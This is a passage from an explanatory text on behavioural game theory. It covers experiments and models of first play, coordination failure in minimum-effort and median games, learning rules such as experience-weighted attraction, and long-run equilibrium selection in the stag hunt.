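| **Play C** | 0, 5 | 1, 5 | 9, 9 |

If both play C, each gets 9 and neither gains by switching, but level-k reasoning never leads them to C. Against a partner who chooses at random, B has the highest average payoff. The best response to B is A, and the best response to A is B, so higher levels alternate between them.

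Nevertheless, 187 of the 300 people used to common interests chose C, compared with 97 of the 300 used to competing interests. In a prisoner's dilemma with a poor third action added, 53% of people used to common interests cooperated, compared with 34% of the others, although defecting never earned less than cooperating. People used to common interests also earned more on average in all four shared games, as Callaway and colleagues had predicted before collecting the data.

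Their explanation is a form of resource-rational analysis, in which people learn rules that earn good payoffs, without too much mental effort, in the games they usually play. When interests are shared, a good rule is to find the outcome in which the worse-off player does best, which means playing C in the table. When interests conflict, it is safer to pick the action with the best guaranteed payoff, which is A. Neither rule requires working out what the partner will do. Playing fifty games in about an hour is also much closer to Conlisk's conditions for learning how much to think than selling two or three houses in a lifetime is.

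Callaway and colleagues built a model that chooses the best mix of such rules for each half of the experiment. They estimated the penalties for mental effort from people's choices but kept them the same for both halves, so any predicted difference in behaviour had to come from the games. In later games that they hadn't used to fit the model, the model correctly predicted the most common action 88% of the time, compared with 80% for a cognitive hierarchy model with noisy choice. The rules model had a clear advantage only in games with common interests, and the two did about equally well when interests conflicted.

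Callaway and colleagues tested whether the people used to common interests had simply grown fonder of their partners. They let players in the cognitive hierarchy model care about each other's payoffs. This improved the model's predictions for common-interest games, but the rules model still did better. The experiment is good evidence that people adapt their rules to the games they meet, but weaker evidence that they choose the best possible rules, because nobody independently measured how much mental effort the rules take.

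### Thousands of games

Most experiments on first play use only a few games, so a model may do well because the games happen to suit it. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues generated 2,416 two-by-two games and collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people. Each person played 20 games against different opponents and saw no results until the end, so they had little chance to learn.

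The researchers trained a neural network, a flexible statistical model that learns patterns from data, to predict how often people would choose each action. They scored other models on a scale where random prediction gets 0% and the network gets 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 22%, while a model with one step of thinking, logit choice and some dislike of risk scored 82%.

To find out what this model was missing, Zhu and colleagues built hybrids in which a neural network set some of the parameters separately for each game. One hybrid kept everyone at two steps of thinking but let the noise vary from game to game, both in players' own choices and in what they expected of others. It scored 96%. Letting the mixture of levels vary too raised the score by only one point. So in these games, knowing how noisy people's choices will be matters much more than knowing exactly how many steps ahead they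 think.

Choices were noisier in games that were harder to work out. Zhu and colleagues measured difficulty with an index based on the payoff table. It accounts for how many steps of reasoning the equilibrium requires, how hard the two actions are to compare, and how large and unequal the payoffs are. In a follow-up with 1,008 people and 500 new games, people took longer over games with a higher index and were less sure of their choices, though the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). A given difference in expected payoff also had less effect on what people chose in the more complex games.

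In the logit choice model, the sensitivity λ depends on the game. This supports Goeree and colleagues' doubt that the value from one experiment should fit another, and it suggests that researchers could predict some of the variation in λ from the payoffs. But the games all had only two actions per player and at least one equilibrium without randomising, which excludes matching pennies. The bonus was also at most 50 cents, so people may have had little reason to think hard.

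### Where learning starts

How people first play a game is the starting point for any learning that follows. In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong designed the cognitive hierarchy model partly to supply this starting point for learning models. These include their own experience-weighted attraction model, which combines reinforcement learning with fictitious play.

In the guessing game, the starting point affects how long learning takes but not where it ends. If everyone always names two-thirds of the last average, a group whose first average is 37 falls below 1 after nine more rounds, and a group whose first average is 60 takes eleven. If the winner is instead whoever comes closest to the average itself, any number is an equilibrium when everyone names it, and players who repeat the last average stay where they began.

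The starting point also decides the outcome in the stag hunt. A step-1 hunter thinks her partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, so she hunts hare, and so does everyone who thinks further ahead. Only step-0 hunters hunt stag, and only half of them do. With τ at 1.5, that is 11% of all hunters, far below the three-quarters needed for learning to lead to stag. A history of common interests might raise the share considerably, as it did in Callaway and colleagues' experiment, where 62% of people chose action C. But a population that started the stag hunt at 62% would still end up hunting hare.

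## Choosing a common effort level: how history selects an equilibrium

Suppose a committee meeting can't start until every member has arrived. Members dislike both starting late and waiting for colleagues, so each wants to arrive exactly when the last of the others does. Everyone arriving on time is an equilibrium, and so is everyone arriving ten minutes late. The example comes from Crawford's *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (1997). The game is a stag hunt with more people and more choices, so it has many more equilibria that a group could learn to play.

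### Seven levels of effort

The best-known experiment on this problem is the minimum-effort game of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each member of a group secretly chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort).

Some of the possible payoffs are:

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
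|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Any effort is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. If one player then raises her effort by one level, she pays 10 cents more and leaves the lowest effort unchanged. If she lowers it by one level, she saves 10 cents but loses 20, because her own effort is now the lowest. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is for everyone to choose 7.

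It is also the riskiest equilibrium. Effort 1 pays 70 cents whatever the others do, while effort 7 can pay as little as 10 cents. If a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, she should choose 7 over 1 only if she thinks there is at least an even chance that all of them will choose 7. She needs to be only 50% sure of a single partner, but 95% sure of each of fourteen others who choose independently.

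### Large groups and pairs

Students at Texas A&M University played this game in groups of 14 to 16 for ten rounds. After each round they learned the group's lowest effort. Their first choices varied widely, with 31% choosing 7 and 2% choosing 1. By the tenth round, 72% were choosing 1 (Crawford 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*).

Some of the groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing. In the first round 84% of the students chose effort 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. They evidently understood that everyone gained from high effort, so strategic uncertainty had probably kept their efforts low before. When the experimenters brought back the cost, 84% of the students dropped to effort 1 within five rounds, even though nearly all of them had just been choosing 7.

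Some of these students then played the same game in pairs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds, although they had just seen effort in a large group fall to the lowest level. When partners changed every round, effort showed no clear trend. Small groups therefore do better, but part of the fixed pairs' success probably came from playing together repeatedly. A player who chooses 7 at a loss in one round may persuade her partner to choose 7 in the next, but she benefits only if they are still paired.

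### When the middle choice decides

In a second experiment, published in 1991, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil made pay depend on the group's median effort, which is the fifth-highest in a group of nine. In the main version, each player earned

$0.60 + $0.10 × median − $0.05 × (median − own effort)².

A player loses 5 cents for being one level away from the median and 45 cents for being three levels away. Every common effort is again an equilibrium, and the payoffs when everyone chooses 7 or everyone chooses 1 are the same as before. But if everyone else chooses 7, a person who chooses 1 now lowers only her own payoff.

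In all twelve trials, which included two variants of the game, the group settled on the first round's median instead of sliding to the bottom or climbing to the top. All six groups in the main version settled below 7.

In *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997) designed a game to test how much a small difference at the start could matter. Seven players each chose a number from 1 to 14, and pay again depended on a player's own choice and the median. The game has two equilibria in which everyone makes the same choice: all choose 3 and earn 60 cents each, or all choose 12 and earn $1.12 each.

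If the median is 7, the best response is 5. The best response to 5 is 4, and the best response to 4 is 3. If the median is 8, the best response is 10. The best response to 10 is 11, and the best response to 11 is 12. Players who respond to the previous round's median move down from 7 and up from 8. Economists therefore call this the continental divide game, after the ridge that sends rain on either side to different oceans.

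Of the ten groups that played the game, five had a first-round median below 7 and moved towards 3. The other five started above 7 and moved towards 12. Camerer and colleagues point out that a few steps of reasoning lead most people to begin with middling numbers, so their model of first play predicts that groups will start on both sides of the divide. It can't predict which side a particular group will start on. That starting side determines whether the group's members end up earning 60 cents or $1.12 a round.

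### What theories without learning predict

In both the minimum and the median game, players strictly prefer to match any common effort they expect the others to choose. Most methods for narrowing down a game's equilibria test whether players would stick to an equilibrium once they expected it, so they don't help here.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 general theory of equilibrium selection chooses between such equilibria. It gives priority to payoff dominance, so it selects 7 in the large-group minimum game. There, 31% of people chose 7 at first, and few chose it by the end. Without that priority, the theory relies on risk dominance and selects 1, which only 2% of people chose at first but most chose by the end. In the main median game, both versions select 7, which 15% of people chose at first and no group reached.

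In 1991, Crawford looked for a better explanation in evolutionary theory, where an equilibrium is stable if it survives a few people departing from it. In the large-group minimum game, everyone choosing 7 is not stable, because if one person chooses a lower effort, all the others would do better to lower theirs too. The only stable equilibrium is everyone choosing 1. In the median game, all seven common efforts are stable, so a group's starting point can determine which one it reaches.

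This fits the pattern of results, but it doesn't explain how the groups got to 1. Suppose three people choose 7, 5 and 3, and each then moves halfway towards the lowest effort. Their next choices are 5, 4 and 3, so the lowest effort is still 3. If everyone keeps adjusting this way, they will all end up at 3. In the experiment, the lowest effort fell in 9 of the 13 cases in which it wasn't already at 1, so in those cases someone must have chosen an effort below the previous round's minimum.

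### Drift from disagreement

Crawford's later model explains this by letting people continue to differ in how they react. Each player's first effort is an average value plus a personal deviation. After that,

new effort = β × (last group outcome) + (1 − β) × (own last effort) + new deviation,

where the group outcome is the minimum or the median, and β, between 0 and 1, measures how far people move towards it. If β is 1, players best-respond to the last round, apart from their deviations. If β gets smaller as experience builds up, the rule can reproduce fictitious play. The deviations average zero, and they shrink as people learn to predict one another. Once they have almost disappeared, the group locks in on a common effort.

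Although the deviations average zero, they push a large group down when the lowest effort counts. The lowest of fifteen efforts drawn from a bell curve is on average 1.74 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of two is only 0.56 below. If fifteen people choose 5.45 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the expected lowest effort is about 2.8. If everyone then moves a quarter of the way towards it, the average falls to about 4.8. Some people will go below 2.8, which gives everyone a lower number to follow in the next round. Similarly, committee members who have had to wait come later next time, and some of them come later than anyone did before.

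The median of a group is as likely to be above the average as below it, so deviations produce no drift in the median game. In general, the model's expected final effort is roughly

average first effort + β × μ × S,

where μ is the expected position of the group outcome, measured in standard deviations from the average, and S is the sum of the standard deviations over all rounds. Crawford estimated the average first effort and β from the experiments. For the large-group minimum game, β was 0.25 and S was very probably at least 10, so the total drift was at least 0.25 × 1.74 × 10, or 4.35 levels.

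| Game | Average first effort | Expected final effort | What groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, 14–16 people | 5.45 | 1.10 or less | Most people fell to 1 |
| Minimum, changing pairs | 4.30 | 4.30 | No clear trend |
| Median, main version | 4.75 | 4.75 | Kept the first median |
| Median, no reward for a higher median | 4.71 | 4.71 | Kept the first median |
| Median, no pay except for an exact match | 6.26 | 6.26 | Kept the first median |

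Although pay in the changing pairs depended on the lower of two efforts, each player in effect faced a median game, so effort shouldn't drift. One more level of effort always costs a player 10 cents, and it gains her 20 cents only if her partner's effort is higher than hers. Since she doesn't know whom she will meet, she should raise her effort until only half the population is above her, which makes the population's median her best response.

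Crawford fitted the model to the same experiments it explains, so the close agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Still, μ comes from probability theory alone, and it accounts for most of the difference between the large-group minimum game and the others. The theory can't predict where people start, so that has to be measured by experiment. In one case, refusing to pay anyone who missed the median raised the average first effort from 4.75 to 6.26.

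The model also suggests it was a little unusual that all twelve median groups stayed at their first median. In the main version, the first round accounts for only 46% of the variation in final medians, and deviations in later rounds account for the rest. With more trials, some groups would probably have left their first median.

### Bidding for a place

A group can also move upward. In a third experiment, published in 1993, 18 people bid in each round for nine places in the median game. In all eight groups, bidding raised the price so high that players could recover it only if the median was 7. Each group settled at 7 within three to five rounds. None of the six groups that played without the auction had settled there.

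Crawford and Bruno Broseta used a similar learning model to explain this result. An auction tends to select the most optimistic people. If the nine highest bidders are also the nine people who would choose the highest efforts, their median is the fifth-highest effort among all 18 people, well above the middle of the whole group, so deviations now push efforts up. Crawford and Broseta estimated that this selection accounts for about half of the improvement. The other half comes from what players infer from the price, since someone who pays that much for a place presumably intends to choose 7 and expects others to do the same.

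### Learning from payoffs not received

Crawford's rule assumes that people can see what their best response would have been. Simple reinforcement learning doesn't, because it strengthens only the actions a player has taken. Crawford found that it adjusts about ten times too slowly in these games. A player who chooses 7 when the lowest effort is 3 earns 50 cents, and reinforcement learning makes her more likely to choose 7 again, even though she would have earned 90 cents by choosing 3.

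Experience-weighted attraction, the model that Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho developed, includes both kinds of payoff. Each action has an attraction, A, which changes after every round:

new A = (φ × N × old A + w × payoff) / new N,

new N = φ × (1 − κ) × N + 1.

The payoff is what the action earned or would have earned. The weight w is 1 for the action the player chose and δ for every other action. N measures how much past experience counts, and φ determines how quickly old experience fades. Attractions are weighted averages of payoffs if κ is 0 and running totals if κ is 1. The player then makes a logit choice based on the attractions.

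If δ is 0, the player ignores payoffs they didn't receive, and the model becomes reinforcement learning. If δ is 1 and κ is 0, it becomes belief learning. An action's attraction is then the average of what it would have earned in the past, which equals its expected payoff if the others repeat their past actions with the same frequencies. With φ at 1 this gives fictitious play, and with φ at 0 the player considers only the last round. In both cases, logit choice adds some noise.

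Most estimates of δ lie between these extremes. If δ is 0.5, the player who chose effort 7 credits that choice with 50 cents and effort 3 with 45 cents. If δ is 0.6, she credits effort 3 with 54 cents, more than the 50 cents for effort 7.

Camerer and colleagues tested the models on seven games. They estimated the parameters from the choices of 70% of the people and used them to predict the choices of the rest. The table shows how often people chose the action that was most likely under each model. "Self-tuning" is a version of experience-weighted attraction explained below.

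| | Experience-weighted attraction | Self-tuning version | Belief learning | Reinforcement learning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental divide game | 47% | 47% | 25% | 45% | 7% |
| Median game | 79% | 74% | 82% | 74% | 14% |
| All seven games, shared parameters | 49% | 51% | 40% | 46% | – |

Belief learning does well in the median game, where choices soon settle down, but poorly in the continental divide game, where people's choices clustered more tightly around 12 than around 3. It can't explain that difference, because being one number off costs 2 cents at either equilibrium. The difference can be explained if δ is 0.5, so that players give half weight to the payoffs from choices they didn't make. A player who chooses 12 when the median is 12 then credits 12 with 112 cents and 11 with 55, a gap of 57. At the low equilibrium, she credits 3 with 60 cents and 4 with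 29, a gap of 31. She therefore comes to favor 12 more quickly than 3.

The general model fits well partly because it has more parameters to adjust, and the best values vary a lot from game to game. In the self-tuning version, formulas based on each player's experience replace all but one of the parameters. For example, φ falls when others surprise the player. If an opponent makes the same choice nine times and then switches, φ drops to 0.19, and the player largely disregards what she learned before. This version predicted best when all the games had to share the same parameters. Its designers ran these tests themselves, but they also applied it to a later guessing-game experiment by other researchers, where it did worse than belief learning and the general model but better than reinforcement learning.

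Camerer and colleagues also calculated how much best-responding to each model's forecasts would have changed a player's earnings. In the continental divide game, the general model would have raised earnings by 5.2% and belief learning by 4.6%, while reinforcement learning would have reduced them by 9.4%. A model can therefore predict the most common choices fairly well and still lower the earnings of a player who follows it, because its forecasts underestimate how fast other people are changing.

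### When effort costs more

None of these learning models requires people to hold correct beliefs, whereas McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium combines noisy logit choice with correct beliefs.

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, tested this idea by changing the cost of effort. Players chose any effort from 110 to 170 and earned, in cents,

lowest effort − c × (own effort).

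Every common effort is still an equilibrium as long as c is between 0 and 1, so changing c from 1/4 to 3/4 doesn't change the set of pure equilibria, meaning those in which nobody randomises. But it does change which mistakes cost more. If c is 1/4, a player who goes 10 above her partner loses 2.5 cents, while one who goes 10 below loses 7.5 cents. If c is 3/4, these losses are reversed. People will therefore tend to err upwards when effort is cheap and downwards when it is expensive, and their partners have reason to follow.

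Six groups of ten students at the University of Virginia played ten rounds in pairs, with a new random partner each time. Average effort started near the middle of the range both when c was 1/4 and when it was 3/4. In the last three rounds, it was 159 at the lower cost and 126 at the higher one. All the students with the lower cost finished above the midpoint of 140, and nearly all of those with the higher cost finished below it.

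In a quantal response equilibrium, the relative frequency f of each effort e satisfies

slope of f at e = λ × f(e) × (share of players above e − c).

More effort raises the minimum only if the partner's effort is higher, so the bracket is the gain from a little more effort minus its cost. Goeree and Holt estimated a λ of about 0.14 for each cent of payoff, so an effort that pays 10 cents more than another is nearly four times as likely to be chosen. With this λ, the predicted averages are 154 and 126.

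λ was estimated from the same data, so a better test is whether it also predicts behavior in other games. For groups of three paid by their median effort, the model predicted average efforts of 150, 140 and 130 at effort costs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The actual averages were 157, about 137 and 113. For groups of three paid by their lowest effort, the prediction was close at a cost of 0.5. At a cost of 0.1, the model predicted 154, but players reached the maximum of 170 after seven rounds and stayed there. The model correctly predicts that effort falls as its cost rises, but it can't represent a group whose members have stopped making mistakes.

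Crawford makes the same criticism of quantal response equilibrium in the minimum-effort game. The theory correctly implies that effort should fall as groups get larger, but it also implies that choices always stay noisy, while real groups often settle on one effort level. It does even worse when history matters. In the continental divide game, the choice it predicted as most likely was right only 5% of the time, less often than random guessing.

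Goeree and Holt argue that their result also counts against theories in which people best-respond to what they saw in the last round, because the best response to any one partner is to match that partner's effort, whatever the cost. This is true, but someone who considers the whole population would choose differently. By the reasoning that applied to the changing pairs, she should raise her effort until the share of people above her equals c. If c is 1/4, three-quarters of people would be at or below her effort, and if c is 3/4, only one-quarter would. In Crawford's model this would make efforts drift up in the first case and down in the second, as they did in the experiment. The experiment is strong evidence that costs matter, but it doesn't show whether they matter through noisy equilibrium or through learning.

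### How common is failure?

The early experiments made low effort famous, but they may have made it look more common than it is. Goeree and Holt suggest a rough guide based on the formula

V = lowest effort − c × (sum of everyone's efforts).

When one player changes her effort, V changes by exactly as much as her payoff does, so players who each try to earn more tend to increase V. If all n players choose the same effort e, V equals e × (1 − nc), which is greatest at the highest effort when nc is below 1 and at the lowest when nc is above 1. With two players, the effort level that maximizes V is also the risk-dominant one.

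In the original minimum-effort game, c was 1/2. With 15 people, nc was 7.5, which strongly favours low effort. For pairs it was exactly 1, where the rule favours neither high nor low effort. Marc Knez and Camerer found that coordination got much worse when a third player joined a pair, and they suggested that three people have a harder time guessing one another's beliefs. But their c was also 1/2, so the third player raised nc from 1 to 1.5. Goeree and Holt's groups of three did not have this trouble when c was low enough.

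Giovanna Devetag and Andreas Ortmann reviewed the evidence and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann later found unusually high efforts in minimum-effort games they ran in Copenhagen. These critics are right that the large-group result depends on an unfavourable combination of many people, costly effort and pay that depends on the lowest effort. The median game is harder to dismiss, because one careless person can't hurt the others and nothing pushes efforts down. All six groups in its main version still settled for less than they could have earned, because too many people had started low.

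## The stag hunt: which convention survives repeated mistakes

A group whose history has led it to hunt stag may not do so forever, because people make mistakes, and over a long enough time even unlikely mistakes will coincide. Some game theorists have concluded that history matters less in the long run, because one of the stag hunt's two conventions is harder to upset than the other. In the game from the first section, two hunters who go after stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes after hare gets 3, and one who goes after stag alone gets nothing.

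### Two basins

Suppose hunters from a large population meet at random in pairs, and a share x of them hunt stag. Stag then pays 4x on average and hare pays 3. The standard model of how the share changes is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. An action spreads if it pays more than the population's average and declines if it pays less:

rate of change of x = x × (payoff from stag − average payoff) = x(1 − x)(4x − 3).

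If 80% hunt stag, the rate is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.032, so the share hunting stag grows. If 70% do, the rate is −0.042 and the share shrinks. The equation comes from biology, but according to *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, it also describes, on average, several kinds of learning, including copying more successful people and some forms of reinforcement learning.

As before, the population ends up hunting stag only if more than three-quarters of it hunts stag at the start. Those starting points are stag's basin of attraction, which has size 1/4, while hare's basin has size 3/4. For a single hunter, stag is a best response as long as the chance of meeting a hare hunter is no more than 1/4, the size of stag's basin.

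In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger basin. A player who fails to match her partner loses 1 if the partner hunts stag and 3 if the partner hunts hare. Stag's basin is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, 1/(1 + 3), or 1/4, so hare is risk-dominant. Stag would become risk-dominant if hunting it together paid more than 6.

### Ten hunters who sometimes err

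The replicator equation leaves out players' mistakes, so a population that starts in one basin of attraction stays there. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population whose members keep making mistakes.

In a simple version of their model, each of ten hunters chooses a best response to what the whole group did in the last round, which is stag if at least eight of them hunted stag and hare otherwise. Each hunter also has a small chance ε of doing the opposite by mistake, independently of the others.

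If the group has been hunting stag and one or two people make a mistake, at least eight still hunt stag, and everyone goes back to it. Three mistakes in the same round leave only seven stag hunters, and the whole group switches to hare. To switch back, eight people would have to err in the same round. When ε is small, the chance per round of a switch from stag to hare is about 120ε³, and the chance of a switch from hare to stag is about 45ε⁸.

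| Chance of a mistake | Average rounds before leaving stag | Average rounds before leaving hare |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 2.7 million |
| 5% | 87 | 620 million |
| 1% | 8,800 | 230 trillion |

With mistakes, the group moves back and forth between the two conventions, and the share of time it spends in each doesn't depend on where it began. At an error rate of 10%, stag is the convention in about one round in 190,000. As the error rate approaches zero, so does stag's share of the time. A state is called stochastically stable if a process like this spends nearly all its time there when mistakes are very rare. Here only all-hare is stochastically stable, because hare has the larger basin and so takes more mistakes to leave.

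Peyton Young published a similar model in the same year, in which people know less. Different people play in each round, and each hears about only a sample of recent choices. Suppose each person hears about five choices. Stag is still the best response if one of the five was hare, but hare is better if two were. Two mistakes can therefore end a stag convention if enough later hunters happen to hear about them, while ending a hare convention takes four mistakes. The mistakes don't have to happen in the same round, as long as people still remember them. Hare is again the stochastically stable convention.

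### How long is the long run?

If the ten hunters go out once a day and each makes a mistake 1% of the time, a stag convention lasts 24 years on average, and the hare convention that replaces it lasts about 600 billion years.

In bigger groups, even the first change can take too long to matter. Among a hundred hunters, 26 have to make a mistake in the same round to end a stag convention. At an error rate of 10%, that takes about 240,000 rounds on average, compared with 14 rounds for ten hunters. So in a large population where everyone responds to everyone else, the starting point is a much better guide to what people will do in any realistic period.

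Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the change can come much sooner if people respond only to a few neighbours. Suppose a hundred hunters live around a lake, and each hunts only with the neighbour on either side. If one of her two neighbours hunts hare, her average payoff is 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so she hunts hare. Two adjacent hunters who hunt hare by mistake in the same round therefore keep each other hunting hare, and their other neighbours join them in the next round. Hare hunting spreads by two people a round and reaches everybody within 49 rounds. Stag can't spread in this way, because a run of stag hunters shrinks from both ends.

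With an error rate of 1%, some pair of neighbours errs together about once in a hundred rounds. If all hundred hunters watched the whole population, the 26 mistakes needed to change the convention would coincide about once in 3 × 10²⁸ rounds.

Having few neighbours speeds up the change but can leave more disorder afterwards. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, studied hunters on a network who take turns at random and make logit choices based on what their neighbours are doing. They proved that the long-run chance that everyone plays the risk-dominant action rises as choices become less noisy and as the network gains links. For a given number of links in a large network, the chance is highest when everyone has about the same number of neighbours.

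In their numerical example, the cooperative action is risk-dominant, so extra links favour cooperation. In our game, extra links favour hare. With ten hunters and a sensitivity λ of 1/4, all ten hunt hare together only 6% of the time if each hunts with two neighbours in a ring, but 99% of the time if each hunts with all nine others.

Most of this difference comes from the size of the payoffs. Someone with nine partners adds up nine payoffs, so she loses more from a wrong choice and makes one less often. If the nine hunts together counted for no more than the two hunts in the ring, the figure would be 8% instead of 99%. The theorem is correct, but I hesitate to apply it to people whose stakes don't grow with the number of people they know.

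### Why do people err?

So far every mistake has been equally likely, whatever the group is doing. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) showed that the long-run outcome depends on this assumption. In the paper's example, two people get 8 each if both choose the first action and 6 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the second action gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The second action is risk-dominant, so equal error rates favour it in the long run.

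But if mistakes are experiments, people who are all earning 8, the most anyone can get, have little reason to make them. People earning 6 might experiment to try to reach the better equilibrium. Suppose the error rate is ε when the group is in the second action's basin and ε^a when it is in the first's. In a large population, the first action prevails in the long run if a is greater than 3/2.

For our ten hunters, a has to be greater than 8/3. If they err 10% of the time when hare is the convention but only 0.1% of the time when stag is, then a is 3 and stag is the convention about 76% of the time. That share approaches 100% as ε gets smaller.

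Bergin and Lipman proved more generally that for any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes, some choice of small error rates produces very nearly the same outcome. Stag survives only if mistakes under stag become rarer at a faster pace than mistakes under hare. If hunters erred a tenth as often under stag as under hare, and that ratio stayed the same as mistakes became rarer, hare would still win in the end.

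Bergin and Lipman didn't claim that such error rates are realistic, but wanted economists to explain why people err before drawing conclusions from their errors. This seems right, because another plausible explanation has the opposite effect. Under logit choice, people make a mistake less often when they lose more by it. A hunter who is the only one to deviate loses 1 under a stag convention and 3 under a hare convention. With λ at 2, she errs 12% of the time under stag and 0.25% of the time under hare, which makes hare even more secure than equal error rates do. So hare does well if mistakes are slips, but stag has a chance if dissatisfied people are experimenting.

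### Hunters who test their beliefs

Under Foster and Young's hypothesis-testing rule from 2003, people change what they do when the evidence contradicts their beliefs. Each player has a belief about how often the other takes each action, and plays a nearly best response to it. From time to time she compares the belief with a run of the other's choices. If the two are too far apart, she rejects the belief and picks a new one at random. Players keep replacing badly wrong beliefs but hold on to roughly right ones, so with suitable settings they spend most of their time near an equilibrium.

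*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) extends the rule so that it also selects between equilibria. A player whose belief passes the test may still replace it because she is dissatisfied. In the simplest case, she does so with probability ξ^u, where u is the payoff she expects and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. If ξ is 0.1, a hunter who expects 3 from hare replaces her belief one time in 1,000, and one who expects 4 from stag does so one time in 10,000.

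One of their examples is exactly our game, and the players hunt stag nearly all the time when ξ is small. Hare's larger basin no longer protects it. A hunter who explores may pick a belief that makes her act against her partner's expectations. Her partner's belief then fails its test, both of them pick new beliefs at random, and they may settle on either equilibrium. One exploration is enough to upset either convention, so the convention under which players explore less lasts longer.

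In general, the rule favours the equilibrium in which the least satisfied player is as satisfied as possible. This helps players who are hard to please. In the café example, suppose each friend gets 2 for meeting at her own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's and 0 if they miss each other. If both explore according to their payoffs, they spend time at both cafés. If the second friend explores as though every payoff were 0.1 lower, she is the one most likely to disrupt meetings at the first friend's favourite, so they end up at her own favourite nearly all the time.

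The theorem requires every belief, however odd, to have a fixed minimum chance of being picked. That is easy to program, but people who form new beliefs from experience may be less flexible. For example, a hunter who has seen only hare hunting for years might seldom consider that her partner would hunt stag.

### Can it pay to be imprecise?

People also differ in how closely they attend to payoffs. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025) asked in *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games* what level of sensitivity to payoffs would evolve if people with higher average payoffs had more offspring. In their model, two players reconsider their actions in random order. Each compares her current payoff with what her other action would have earned, and switches with a probability given by a logit function of the difference.

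If both players in our game have a sensitivity of 1, they hunt stag together 11% of the time and hare together 81%. If both have a sensitivity of 2, they hunt stag together less than 2% of the time. Responding more strongly to payoffs makes them better at avoiding mismatches, but it also keeps them at the worse equilibrium more of the time.

A careless partner can change this. Suppose one hunter tosses a coin to choose between stag and hare whenever she reconsiders, while the other always switches to a best response. When the first hunts stag, the second soon joins her, and they hunt stag together 37.5% of the time. Each earns 3 on average, the same as two careful hunters who always hunt hare. If hunting stag alone earned 1 instead of 0, each would average 3.125, even though hare would still be risk-dominant.

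In many stag hunts of this kind, Couto and colleagues found that an evolving population splits into one group that becomes very sensitive to payoffs and another that chooses almost at random. The split raises average payoffs, and it happens even though the model includes no penalty for thinking. The split occurs only when hare is risk-dominant. When stag is risk-dominant, greater sensitivity makes both players hunt stag more often, so sensitivity keeps rising. These results come from mathematics and simulations, so they show that imprecision could be useful in such games, but not that human imprecision evolved for this reason.

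### What people do

Experiments last for dozens of rounds, not millions, so they can't test which convention survives in the long run. But they can test whether people start in stag's basin of attraction, and whether they then move as the theory predicts.

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) collects data from eight earlier experiments with 970 people, who changed partners between rounds and couldn't talk beforehand. Three of the experiments included a game equivalent to ours, which 110 people played. In the first round, 60% of them hunted stag, while the cognitive hierarchy model with τ at 1.5 predicts 11%.

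That is still below three-quarters, so a single large population should have moved towards hare. By the eighth round the average had fallen only to 56%, but in some sessions everybody was hunting stag and in others nobody was. This is roughly what we should expect from small groups that happened to start on different sides of the threshold, as in the continental divide game.

The size of the basin doesn't explain everything. In 2001 Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck compared three stag hunts that differed in how much a mismatch cost. Stag's basin was 0.2 in all three, so hunters should have chosen stag only if they were at least 80% sure their partners would too. The table gives the cost of a mismatch as a multiple of what each player gains when both hunt stag instead of hare. Dal Bó and colleagues' figures for the first game also include people from a later experiment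 by Dimitri Dubois and colleagues.

| Loss from hunting hare when the partner hunts stag | Loss from hunting stag when the partner hunts hare | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.36 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | 8 | 53% | 31% |

People hunted stag less often, and gave it up faster, when mismatches cost more. Exact best responses would be the same in all three games, but logit choice predicts a difference because it depends on the size of the payoff gaps. Another possible reason is that the last game offers the smallest reward for cooperation compared with its risks, since the costs are measured relative to the gain from hunting stag together.

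Most of the earlier experiments used games with similar basins, so Dal Bó and colleagues designed a new one with more variety. In each of 15 rounds, 70 students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once with the same partner, and they never met the same partner twice. Two stag hunters got 90 points each and two hare hunters got 60, while the payoffs for mismatches varied. At the end, the researchers paid each student for one randomly chosen game, at $35 per 100 points. Half of the games were:

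| Size of stag's basin | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.33 | 44% | 10% |
| 0.47 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 0.68 | 81% | 96% |
| 0.77 | 84% | 97% |

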